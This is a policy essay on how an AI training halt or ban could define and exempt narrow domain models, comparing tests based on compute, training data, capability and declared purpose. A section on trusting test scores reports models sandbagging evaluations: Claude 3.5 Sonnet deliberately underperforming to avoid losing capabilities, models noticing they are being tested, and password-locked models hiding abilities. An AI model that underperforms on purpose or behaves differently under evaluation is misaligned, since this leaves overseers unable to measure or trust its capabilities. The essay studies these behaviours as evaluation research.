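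Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model from Meta, is a real example. It was trained with more than 10²³ operations on data that included protein and gene databases. Epoch AI concludes that the lower threshold probably did not apply to it because most of its data were not biological. Epoch AI also counts about 7 billion known protein sequences, which come to 1.4 trillion tokens at 200 amino acids each. A frontier language model trained on 10 trillion tokens could have included all of them, and its training data would still have been only 14 percent biological.

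Under a halt, developers would have an incentive to make general-purpose runs look specialized. A company with 2 trillion tokens of web text could add slightly more than 2 trillion letters of DNA and describe the result as primarily a genome model. This padding takes extra compute. If the rule requires more than half of the data to come from the exempt field, padding doubles the size of the run. An 80 percent requirement multiplies the size by five, and a 95 percent requirement by twenty. A high threshold would therefore deter some developers, but perhaps not one that otherwise couldn't train a model at all.

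Neither the order nor the Commerce Department defined "primarily". The department's proposed reporting rule, in the Federal Register (2024), left the biological models to "a separate survey". It repeated the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which begins "trained on broad data". A model trained almost entirely on DNA arguably fails that definition, even though the order's lower threshold was written for such models. The proposed rule also didn't specify how broad the data had to be, and its reporting duty for training runs depended only on the number of operations.

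*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "foundation model" from Stanford University, where researchers coined it in 2021, to federal bills, Biden's orders and a California law. The paper finds that drafters often copy entire definitions with little idea of the assumptions behind them. "Broad data" fairly describes what companies use to build language models, but a legal test needs a unit for measuring breadth and a numerical threshold.

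### Four ways to measure breadth

The simplest rule would ban general web text from exempt runs. It would be easy to explain, and it would deny the exemption to the usual training runs for language models. But books, film subtitles, court records and private code archives aren't obviously web text, and together they cover most of what people write about.

An allow-list is stricter because it names the permitted kinds of data, such as amino acid sequences, satellite images and weather station readings, and excludes everything else. Software can do much of the checking, since a file of DNA should contain little besides the letters A, C, G and T. A determined cheat could evade this check by rewriting English in those four letters, an encoding that Breslow and colleagues mention when explaining how they designed their puzzles. A sequence of four DNA letters has 256 possible combinations, enough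 to represent any byte of text, so the disguised document would be four times as long. Inspectors could probably catch this by comparing samples with public genome databases. A more ordinary drawback of an allow-list is that a laboratory with a new kind of sensor would have to wait for someone to add its data to the list.

A third method measures each field's share of the tokens. Software would have to label the data, which may not take much compute. Rathi and Radford built low-compute classifiers that mark individual tokens as medical or not, and filtering out the medical tokens still worked when some labels were wrong, given enough pre-training compute. But each field's share depends on how the developer splits the data into tokens. Evo 2 treats each DNA letter as one token. Counted that way, a dataset of 3 trillion DNA letters and 1 trillion tokens of text is 75 percent DNA. If the developer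 groups the letters in threes, the same dataset is 50 percent DNA. A treaty would have to prescribe a standard way to count, perhaps in bytes.

Even an accurate share can be misleading, because a small share of a large run can still be a lot of text. Suppose a run uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 80 percent protein sequences and 20 percent web text. If each token takes the same compute to process, the run spends 0.2 × (5 × 10²³) = 10²³ FLOP on text. That is more than the whole training run of the 7-billion-parameter language model described earlier, which took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. If the mixed model had 20 billion parameters, it would train on about 830 billion tokens of text, nearly three times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Most people would call it a protein model, but it would probably be a usable language model too.

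The problem gets worse as runs grow. If a halt exempted every run with at least 80 percent protein data, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could use 10²⁴ on text, which is the most that MIRI's draft allows for any run. A better rule would limit the FLOP used on data from outside the exempt field. If the limit were 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft, outside data could make up 2 percent of a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP but only 0.1 percent of a run of 10²⁵. In the larger run, a classifier that wrongly marked 1 percent of the permitted tokens as outside data would count ten times the limit, even if the run used no outside data. Software will rarely confuse proteins with English, but it could easily make that many mistakes when separating medical writing from other writing.

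The last method is a statistical index of diversity. One standard formula turns the shares *p* of the different fields into an effective number of fields:

effective number of fields = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

A dataset split evenly among ten fields scores 10, and the 80–20 mixture above scores 1.65. A dataset of only web text scores 1, the same as pure protein data, unless someone first divides the text by subject. The index therefore depends on the list of fields, and a state could argue for whichever list suited its own laboratories. Heim and Koessler count diversity as part of data quality, which they say has no objective or standardised measure. In their rough comparison of possible metrics, the amount and quality of data track risk about as well as compute does, but are harder to measure.

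### Scientific papers, code and mathematics

All four methods work best when the exempt data contain no human language. A paper about protein folding counts as biology, but it is also several thousand words of English that explain a problem, plan experiments and argue about the results. A developer could train only on biology papers, score 100 percent on a subject test and still end up with a language model. Meta came fairly close to this with Galactica, which was trained mainly on scientific papers and reference works and could answer questions and write encyclopedia-style articles.

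An exemption could avoid this by specifying the form of the data as well as the subject, so that it covers protein sequences but not papers about proteins. A strict rule on form would exclude some of the medical models that a halt is supposed to spare, because developers often train scan-reading models on images paired with radiologists' written reports. European guidance instead looks partly at whether the finished model can generate language.

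Mathematics and code are harder to classify, because they look narrow but may teach reasoning that is useful elsewhere. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that had become good at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other kinds of task.

Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B. They took two copies of the base model, which had only been through pre-training, and trained both further on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct answers.

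| Test (percent correct) | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. Imitation made the model worse at programming and at following instructions, while reinforcement improved its programming by 11 points. A test that sorted the problems by subject would have classified the two runs the same way. Inspectors also can't examine most of the text used in reinforcement learning in advance, because it consists of the model's own attempts, which don't exist until the run is under way.

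These results don't show that mathematics alone produces a general-purpose model. Qwen3-14B had already trained on 36 trillion tokens covering a wide range of subjects, and reinforcement learning may only have brought out abilities it already had. A model trained from scratch on only equations might learn no programming at all. The experiment is better evidence about post-training, where a "mathematics only" exemption would let a developer improve a general model broadly.

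Sorting training data by subject may also miss what the examples teach. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Some solutions shared a topic with the test problems, such as probability or geometry. Others came from a different topic but used the same method, such as double counting, which means counting the same collection in two ways and comparing the results. Training on the same method helped more than training on the same topic in all 40 comparisons. The experiment covered only mathematics, so it can't show how far learning a method helps in other fields. But if this pattern held more widely, a classifier could label every token's field correctly and still misjudge what the data teaches a model to do.

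### Synthetic data and inherited parameters

A developer can also use a general-purpose model to write data that would count as domain-specific. Suppose a company asks a strong language model for ten million conversations between doctors and patients, each with a detailed treatment plan and some computer code to analyse the test results. Every document is about medicine, but a model trained on them could learn conversation, planning and programming. Training on another model's output in this way is called distillation. It can also produce a more capable model within a FLOP limit, and here it would let a general-purpose run be labelled as medical.

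Huan and colleagues' experiment hints at how this might work. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions that the first copy imitated, and although the problems were all mathematical, that copy's score on ACPBench, a test of planning, rose from 10.7 to 68.6 percent. Qwen3-32B's solutions can't be credited with all of that gain, because the copy that learned by reinforcement reached 65.4 percent without seeing any of them. The original model may also have scored so low partly because it didn't answer in the expected form. So training on a dataset labelled as mathematics can come with a large gain in planning, but this experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the synthetic text.

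Banning all synthetic data would be a poor remedy, because biologists depend on it. When Epoch AI surveyed the field, the main public archive of experimentally determined protein structures had about 213,000 entries. AlphaFoldDB, which holds structures predicted by AlphaFold, had 214 million, about a thousand times as many. Developers of new protein models train on both. A treaty could instead allow synthetic data from models that qualify as narrow and forbid it from general-purpose ones. Developers would then have to document the source of each synthetic file, which is harder to establish for text than for protein structures.

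A run can also start from the parameters of a general-purpose model. Epoch AI's survey includes Llama-molinst-protein-7b, which was made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on instructions about the structure and function of proteins. An inspector who looked only at the fine-tuning data would find protein material throughout, but the model keeps much of what LLaMA learned from its original training text. Epoch AI classes it as not primarily biological for that reason. Med-PaLM 2, the medical model that Google built from PaLM 2, raises the same difficulty.

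A workable data test therefore has to either count the data behind every earlier version of the model, or require an exempt run to start from random parameters or a model that has already passed the test. The second rule is simpler, but it would rule out building medical models from general-purpose ones, which is cheap and common. Many medical developers couldn't afford to train a model from scratch.

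### Why a data test needs a compute threshold

None of the laws and halt proposals discussed so far relies on a data test alone. Biden's order also set a compute threshold for its biological category. Miotti's treaty and MIRI's draft set their main limits in FLOP, and the exemptions that Scher and colleagues add cover activities, such as self-driving cars, rather than kinds of data. Rathi and Radford present filtering as a way for developers to make a model safer, and don't suggest using it to decide which runs are legal.

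Data alone would make a poor legal test because it ignores scale. A student who trains a tiny model on Wikipedia in an afternoon uses far broader data than Evo 2 was trained on. No one has proposed a treaty to ban training runs that small, and a compute threshold would exempt them.

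## Can a test of what the model can do draw the line?

Compute and training data matter to a halt only because they affect what the finished model can do. A capability test would measure that directly and would settle several cases that the other tests get wrong. Evo 2, the genome model, used more than twice the FLOP that MIRI's draft allows, but it would fail an exam in law or programming as completely as a weather model would. A capability test would also correctly rank Llama 3 8B and Falcon 180B, which the same limit puts on the wrong sides of the line.

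Scher and colleagues accept a capability test in principle, since their treaty aims to stop progress before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research. They use FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, only because capability is so hard to forecast.

### Knowing what a run will produce

A ban on training has to apply before the model exists, but evaluators need a model to test. They could instead forecast the result from smaller runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-4. It trained much smaller models with the same methods, fitted a curve to their results and extended the curve. Runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute were enough to predict its final error at guessing the next word. Runs with at most a thousandth predicted how often it would solve a selection of programming problems. Both forecasts were close. Inspectors could ask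 for the same kind of forecast without requiring much extra compute. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need trial runs of about 10²⁰ or 10²¹ FLOP, which are too small to require approval under MIRI's draft.

OpenAI also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given what the gambler knew at the time, whatever the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, so a forecaster would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it got nearly every question right.

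Performance on long tasks is especially hard to forecast. Suppose breaking into a computer network takes 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will succeed in 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, of its attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed in about 60 percent. An evaluator who recorded only completed break-ins would see almost no successes from the first model and frequent successes from the next. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that finer measures show steadier improvement. Inspectors should therefore probably score the individual steps, though they would still have to know which steps matter and how many a real attack takes.

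Forecasts also depend on the large run using the same training method as the small ones. A developer with a new algorithm has no earlier curve to extrapolate from, and the developer chooses which small runs to show.

Evaluators can instead test the model during training, using the checkpoints (copies of the parameters) that developers regularly save in case of hardware failure. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, even in the middle of a run. On that schedule, a run that came under monitoring at 10²² FLOP and was heading for 10²⁴ would stop for tests at 4 × 10²², 1.6 × 10²³ and 6.4 × 10²³. If the model became dangerous just after the third test, more than a third of the training would still take place before anyone tested it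 again.

Checkpoints also tend to look weaker than the models they turn into. A language model partway through pre-training does little except continue text, and it needs post-training before it can reliably follow instructions or use tools. Developers also usually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of a run, which improves the model noticeably in a short time. Inspectors would therefore have to post-train each checkpoint before testing it, and set the threshold below the capability they fear, by a margin they would again have to guess.

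A test during training is useful only if somebody can act on the result, so MIRI's draft lets its technical body order a pause. Developers may be less willing to obey an order that wastes more money. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $700,000, and a company could probably afford to abandon one. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $700 million, and its owner would contest every doubtful test score. Stop orders are therefore most practical where a low compute limit already applies. They also leave a partly trained model that has failed a safety test, and somebody has to guard or delete it.

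### A score across ten human abilities

Even with perfect forecasts, drafters would have to specify the capability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to define general capability. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

To make this measurable they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from decades of test results. They took ten broad abilities from it, gave each a weight of 10 percent, and chose tests for the narrower skills within each. A system's AGI score is the total. They scored two models from OpenAI:

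| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

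This test would separate domain models from general ones very well. AlphaFold would score about zero, however good it became at predicting protein shapes, because no item on the list measures that.

It works less well as a limit on danger. Suppose a treaty banned models that scored more than 60. GPT-5's successor could cross the line by gaining four points for hearing and vision, without getting any better at writing malicious code or doing AI research. A slow, text-only model that stored no lasting memories could get full marks for everything else and still not exceed 60. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, while a halt aimed at superintelligence is mostly meant to prevent abilities beyond that level. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a successor that proved important new theorems would gain no points there.

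Requiring a minimum in every ability instead of a total would make evasion even easier, since a developer could leave out hearing. Owners can also partly make up for a missing ability afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers already use very long inputs and search tools to compensate for the lack of long-term memory. They didn't propose their score as a legal threshold, and they separately define several dangerous kinds of AI, including systems that could create pandemic pathogens and systems that could improve AI by themselves.

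### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre, FLI's president, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI becomes hard to control when it combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with one or two of these properties already existed and were often useful. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting protein structures, but it is narrow and doesn't act on its own. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. GPT-4 was general and fairly intelligent but mostly just responded to prompts.

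Aguirre would require developers of a system strong in two of these properties to register its training with a national authority. Developers of a system strong in all three would need an approved safety plan before training began. But his outright ban depends on computation rather than on these properties. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, or running at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

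Autonomy is the hardest of the three to judge from a training run, because much of it comes from software that people add later. A short program that feeds a model's answers back to it and lets it run commands can turn a chatbot into an agent. A developer could train a general and intelligent model, describe it truthfully as a question-answering tool, and leave customers to add the software that makes it autonomous. Inspectors would have to test the model with such software attached.

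Newer wording from Aguirre, quoted approvingly by the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, addresses some of this. Under that wording, developers could continue work on narrowly scoped tools and on any system they can reasonably expect to be "significantly below the current frontier in software development, cyber, and autonomous capabilities". They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a competent independent authority, with high assurance, that they can keep those systems aligned and under control.

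Comparing a model with the frontier is easier than judging whether it has human-level intelligence, because evaluators can give the same tasks to two models. Under a halt, the frontier would also stay roughly where it was on the day the halt began, so the standard wouldn't loosen with every release, as it would without a halt, provided evaluators kept the old models to compare against. Nobody knows the result of a run beforehand, so "reasonably expected" requires only an honest forecast from the developer, which a regulator could check against the developer's trial runs. The exemption for narrow tools applies first and doesn't depend on capability, so work on a flaw-finding program might continue even if it led the world in cybersecurity, though somebody would still have to decide what "narrowly scoped" means.

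### The Sanders-Casar bill

The fullest attempt to write a capability test into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It has a permanent ban based on capability and a temporary pause based on compute.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Evaluators could at least begin to check the first definition with ordinary tests. Nobody can safely run a full test of the second, so evaluators would have to test for parts of it, such as evading shutdown or acquiring money and computers, and judge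 whether those abilities together meet the definition.

Small changes in the wording of a capability test can change which models a ban covers. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September with a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would have covered AGI as well as superintelligence. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and its president said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By the day the bill was introduced, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described a ban on systems that exceed human ability. If Astra is AGI, the first wording would have outlawed it, but the second might not.

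The word "superintelligence" has acquired a second meaning in Washington. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that he would use it for AI because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). If a treaty banned superintelligence without defining it, the ban could cover all AI under the US government's usage, including spam filters.

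The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. It lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence, each called a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and bans any system that has even one. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, included subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous abilities.

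The sponsors based the pause on training compute, and the bill's official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, Stan reports. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

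Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported, but the sponsors' one-page summary has no exemption for narrow systems. Domain models avoid the pause mainly because they fall below its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Evo 2 would need more than four times its training compute to reach that threshold, and ESM3, the protein model, would need about ten times. A domain model that passed the threshold would be paused along with the chatbots.

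The bill's pause can apply before training starts because anyone can estimate FLOP in advance. Its capability ban instead relies on the threat of punishment. A developer who trains a forbidden system may face up to 20 years in prison, and the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, Reason notes. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A company that forecast carefully and still trained a forbidden system might therefore have a defence, while one that saw warning signs at a checkpoint and carried on might not. This makes the developer, who knows more about the run than an inspector does, responsible for predicting the result. But it may also discourage some developers from checking closely for warning signs, and it does nothing about a model that already exists by the time of the trial.

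### What the precursor list would catch

Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement, when they introduced the bill, that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. If the sponsors are right about the models, developing or even possessing one would be illegal.

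A court wouldn't have to accept a press release as proof of what a model can do. It could also read "automate" as covering the whole process of AI research, from choosing the question to running the experiments, and current models might not meet that test. They would be harder to exclude under the phrase "greatly accelerate". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. Reason acknowledges that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

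METR's figure also measures a company's progress, which depends on its staff and chips as well as its models. The same model might speed up research at Anthropic but not at a hospital. This matters for Casar's latest idea, a "skinny bill" that would drop the five other traits and target only recursive self-improvement, one of the hardest to define. He has called the bill a priority for the new Congress.

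The sponsors could also reply that they partly intend to catch current models. Sanders says companies are losing control of the AI they already have, and some of the people who build it agree with him. Fortune lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters. Some banned models might also avoid destruction. In the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from frontier systems and destroy only superintelligence. That would soften the ban if removal works, but the department would need a reliable test to know whether it had worked. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by restricting only new training and letting people keep using old models.

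Reason also complains that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This is true of any halt. People who think humanity might not recover from the first serious accident see no point in a law that applies only after one has happened.

Marcus had a different objection. On 3 September, before the sponsors introduced the bill, he wrote that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He supports an AI agency and might support a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But he wanted a condition that companies could eventually meet instead of a ban that only Congress could lift.

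The sponsors can partly answer the objection that the US would be acting alone. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent it elsewhere. Those efforts might work slowly or not at all, while the domestic pause would begin immediately. The ban's permanence is harder to defend. If researchers learned to control superintelligent systems, the ban would still forbid them until legislators changed it.

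Marcus also called the bill naive about benchmarking, which means measuring models with standard tests, and worried that authoritarian governments would game the rules. He knows the subject well, having co-authored the ten-ability framework with Hendrycks. But his objection also applies to Aguirre's wording, which Marcus recommends as a template, because nobody can tell whether a system is far below the frontier in software development without a benchmark.

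Neither critic says much about domain models, and the precursor list may treat them worse than the pause does. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, beat professional players partly by bluffing. If the list is read literally, Pluribus deceives humans, although legislators can't have had it in mind. A program that security staff use to find flaws in their own software could also help someone break into other people's. Whether it has the hacking trait might depend on whether it only reports flaws or also writes code to exploit them. Many of these tools do both, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

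Evo 2 is a more serious case. It falls well below the compute threshold for the pause, but a biologist could ask whether a model that writes DNA gives "uplift" to the design of biological weapons. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data to reduce that risk. Anyone can download the parameters, so if a prosecutor decided that the precaution wasn't enough, laboratories with a copy might possess a banned system.

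Drafters could require both a listed trait and some measure of generality. This would exempt Pluribus and probably the flaw-finding tool, but also the dangerous biological models. The combined test makes sense for most of the listed traits, which are worrying because they could help a general system escape control. But help with weapons needs a separate rule, like the one Biden's order had for biological models.

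### How far a test score can be trusted

All of these definitions need measurements, but a model doesn't have one fixed score. Kelly and colleagues (2026), a group of Google researchers, showed this with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people but that some model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. Those five averaged 86 percent when a question counted as correct only if the model got it and its close variants right on every try. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without revealing its worst.

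A halt needs both figures, for different purposes. If a model solves a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then in *n* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

chance of succeeding every time = *p*ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but only a 0.0006 percent chance of succeeding in all ten. The first measure is the relevant one for an attacker trying to break into a server, who can usually try again. A company replacing its accountants needs consistent success, which is closer to what the second measures. The treaty defines a general-purpose model as one that can "competently" do many tasks, which sounds like a minimum level of reliability. A developer would welcome that reading, because a model could then be unreliable enough to be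 legal and still capable enough to be dangerous. Drafters would have to fix the number of attempts and how long the model may reason about each, because more computation per answer raises the score.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so this finding applies most directly to tests of behaviour, where a model that suspects a test can behave better than it otherwise would. In a test of capability, such as skill at chemistry, the model could understate its ability but not overstate it.

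Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) produced that effect in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They told models to pursue a goal that required mathematics, then gave them an arithmetic test. Some of the models first read a document saying that developers would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got 99 percent right when a high score was to its advantage and 34 percent when it had read the warning. The set-up was artificial, and the experimenters supplied the goal. But a law under which high-scoring models lose capabilities or are destroyed would create a real incentive much like this one, and later models could well have learned about the law from their training data.

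The developer has a similar incentive and more ways to act on it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password would have thought the models were weak. A little further training usually restored the hidden ability, and a few good demonstrations of the task were often enough. This is encouraging, provided that inspectors can train the model as well as question it, and know which abilities to look for.

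Other abilities are undeveloped rather than hidden. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, a model that had seemed hardly able to plan passed most of a planning test after further training on only mathematics problems. In their summary of the Sanders-Casar bill, the sponsors try to cover such cases by including systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the banned level, but they give no measure of ease.

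A treaty could use FLOP to measure how easily a model can be improved. The obvious threshold is the 10²² FLOP that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, which the sixteen H100s it lets anyone keep could perform in about a week. For a model trained at the draft's upper limit, that is only 1 percent more training, but Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that so little can sometimes improve a model drastically. If evaluators used less than 10²² FLOP trying to improve a model before they tested it, they would be testing a weaker model than its owners could legally produce a week later.

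## Can a declared purpose draw the line, and who would judge it?

Most people who want a halt to spare cancer research are thinking about what the models are for. They would stop a company from training the next frontier chatbot but let a hospital group train a tumour detector, even if both runs used the same number of chips. Under a purpose test, the rule would allow or ban a training run based on what the model is for.

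Developers know what a run is for before it starts, so under a purpose test inspectors wouldn't have to forecast everything the finished model could do. The test also leaves room for large, useful runs. The genome model Evo 2 is over the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but a treaty that exempted genome research could permit a successor ten times the size. And as algorithms improve, a fixed FLOP limit permits steadily more capable models, while the purpose of a weather-forecasting run stays the same.

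A weakness of relying on a declared purpose is that a company could call a general-purpose model a medical one. The company might not be lying, since a better general model would probably be better at medicine too.

### Statement, design and approval

Drafters can take "purpose" to mean what the developer says, what the design of the run shows, or what an authority has approved.

Statements of purpose are the easiest evidence to collect, and the European Union's AI Act relies on them in part. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works fairly well for products, because a company selling software that reads medical scans has to tell hospitals what it does. A training run has no customers yet, so a false description would mislead only the inspector.

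Declarations can still be useful as a record to check research against. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance. A violation would then mean that either the authority misclassified the plan or the researchers evaded the register, so it would be harder to claim a misunderstanding. Scher, the first-named author of MIRI's draft, also suggests that several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that their organisation is doing no restricted research. This would take few resources, but he expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary.

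Under a rule based on design, inspectors would ignore the declared purpose and judge what the developer is building. A model that takes in a scan and produces only the outline of a tumour is hard to use for anything else without retraining. Med-PaLM 2 takes in English and produces English, so it is a language model by design, whatever Google built it for. Inspectors could look at the form of the output, the training data, the starting parameters and the size of the run relative to the task.

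A stricter version would refuse the exemption to any system that other developers could easily adapt to a different field. That would probably catch too much. Software that learns to outline tumours can also learn to outline roads in satellite photographs, so it would lose the exemption even though there is no need for a treaty to stop it.

A model can also have a narrow purpose but a general-purpose design. In 2024 the self-driving car company Waymo described EMMA, a research model for driving built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which could already write essays.

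Approval makes purpose a legal status, so a run is medical if the authority has approved it as medical. Developers then know how their runs are classified. But the authority still has to base its decision on the developer's statement, the design or a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

### What MIRI's draft exempts

MIRI's draft uses all of these somewhere, but the carve-outs in Article IV, for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and whatever else the director-general considers safe, do little more than name activities. The article sets no limit on the size of an exempt run, no expiry date and no rule about who may use the model afterwards. Scher and colleagues leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would write later, so some of these gaps are deliberate.

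The treaty has a gap that affects exactly the models that are hardest to classify. Its carve-outs can give a presumption of approval to runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but the clause doesn't mention the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Suppose a company wants to use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to adapt an old language model to medicine. The run would be five times the post-training limit but within the range where a medical carve-out could presume approval, so both the company and an inspector who wanted to stop the run could cite the treaty.

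Article VIII, on research, has a broader exemption. It leaves research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, unrestricted as long as the research "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] levels". This rule combines a purpose test with a capability test. The capability test is harder to apply to research than to a finished model, because the reviewer has to predict what other people will do with an idea.

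The draft needs the condition because AI research is itself a science, and a system for discovering better training algorithms would fit the words "scientific discovery". But the draft words the condition in two ways. The draft's next paragraph permits and encourages application-specific research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", but omits the words about ASI levels. A method that made language models slightly better at everything, but left them far from superintelligent, would arguably meet the first version but not the second.

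Research with a narrow purpose has produced general methods before. In 2015 researchers at the University of Freiburg published U-Net, a neural network for outlining structures in biomedical images. By 2022 a network of the same type was at the core of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The transformer design that language models now share first appeared in a 2017 paper mainly about machine translation. A reviewer judging by purpose would have cleared both projects, and even one judging by effect would have found it very hard to foresee the later uses and stop either.

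Scher acknowledges that predicting the later effects of research is "inherently difficult", and his 2026 paper leaves open which research a halt should restrict. According to a summary of his talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he also acknowledges the problem of telling benign AI activities from dangerous ones.

The draft would give the question to a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state. The division would interpret the boundary and sort restricted research into "controlled", which may continue under monitoring, and "banned". An earlier version, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, has the same two classes. Researchers could ask the division for a ruling, which is better than guessing, but the division would have the same trouble predicting what their work might lead to.

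### An assumed purpose

Under Article II of the draft, AI development that breaks the Article IV limits without explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The article provides no way to rebut the assumption.

This matters because Article XII lets member states take "protective actions" against projects aimed at superintelligence. These usually start with measures such as sanctions, with sabotage or military attack as a last resort. Without a carve-out, a university that trained a protein model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would, on paper, be in the same class as a secret superintelligence project. Protective actions must be necessary and proportionate, so this wouldn't justify a military attack on the university. But the university couldn't overturn the assumption by proving that it only wanted to study proteins.

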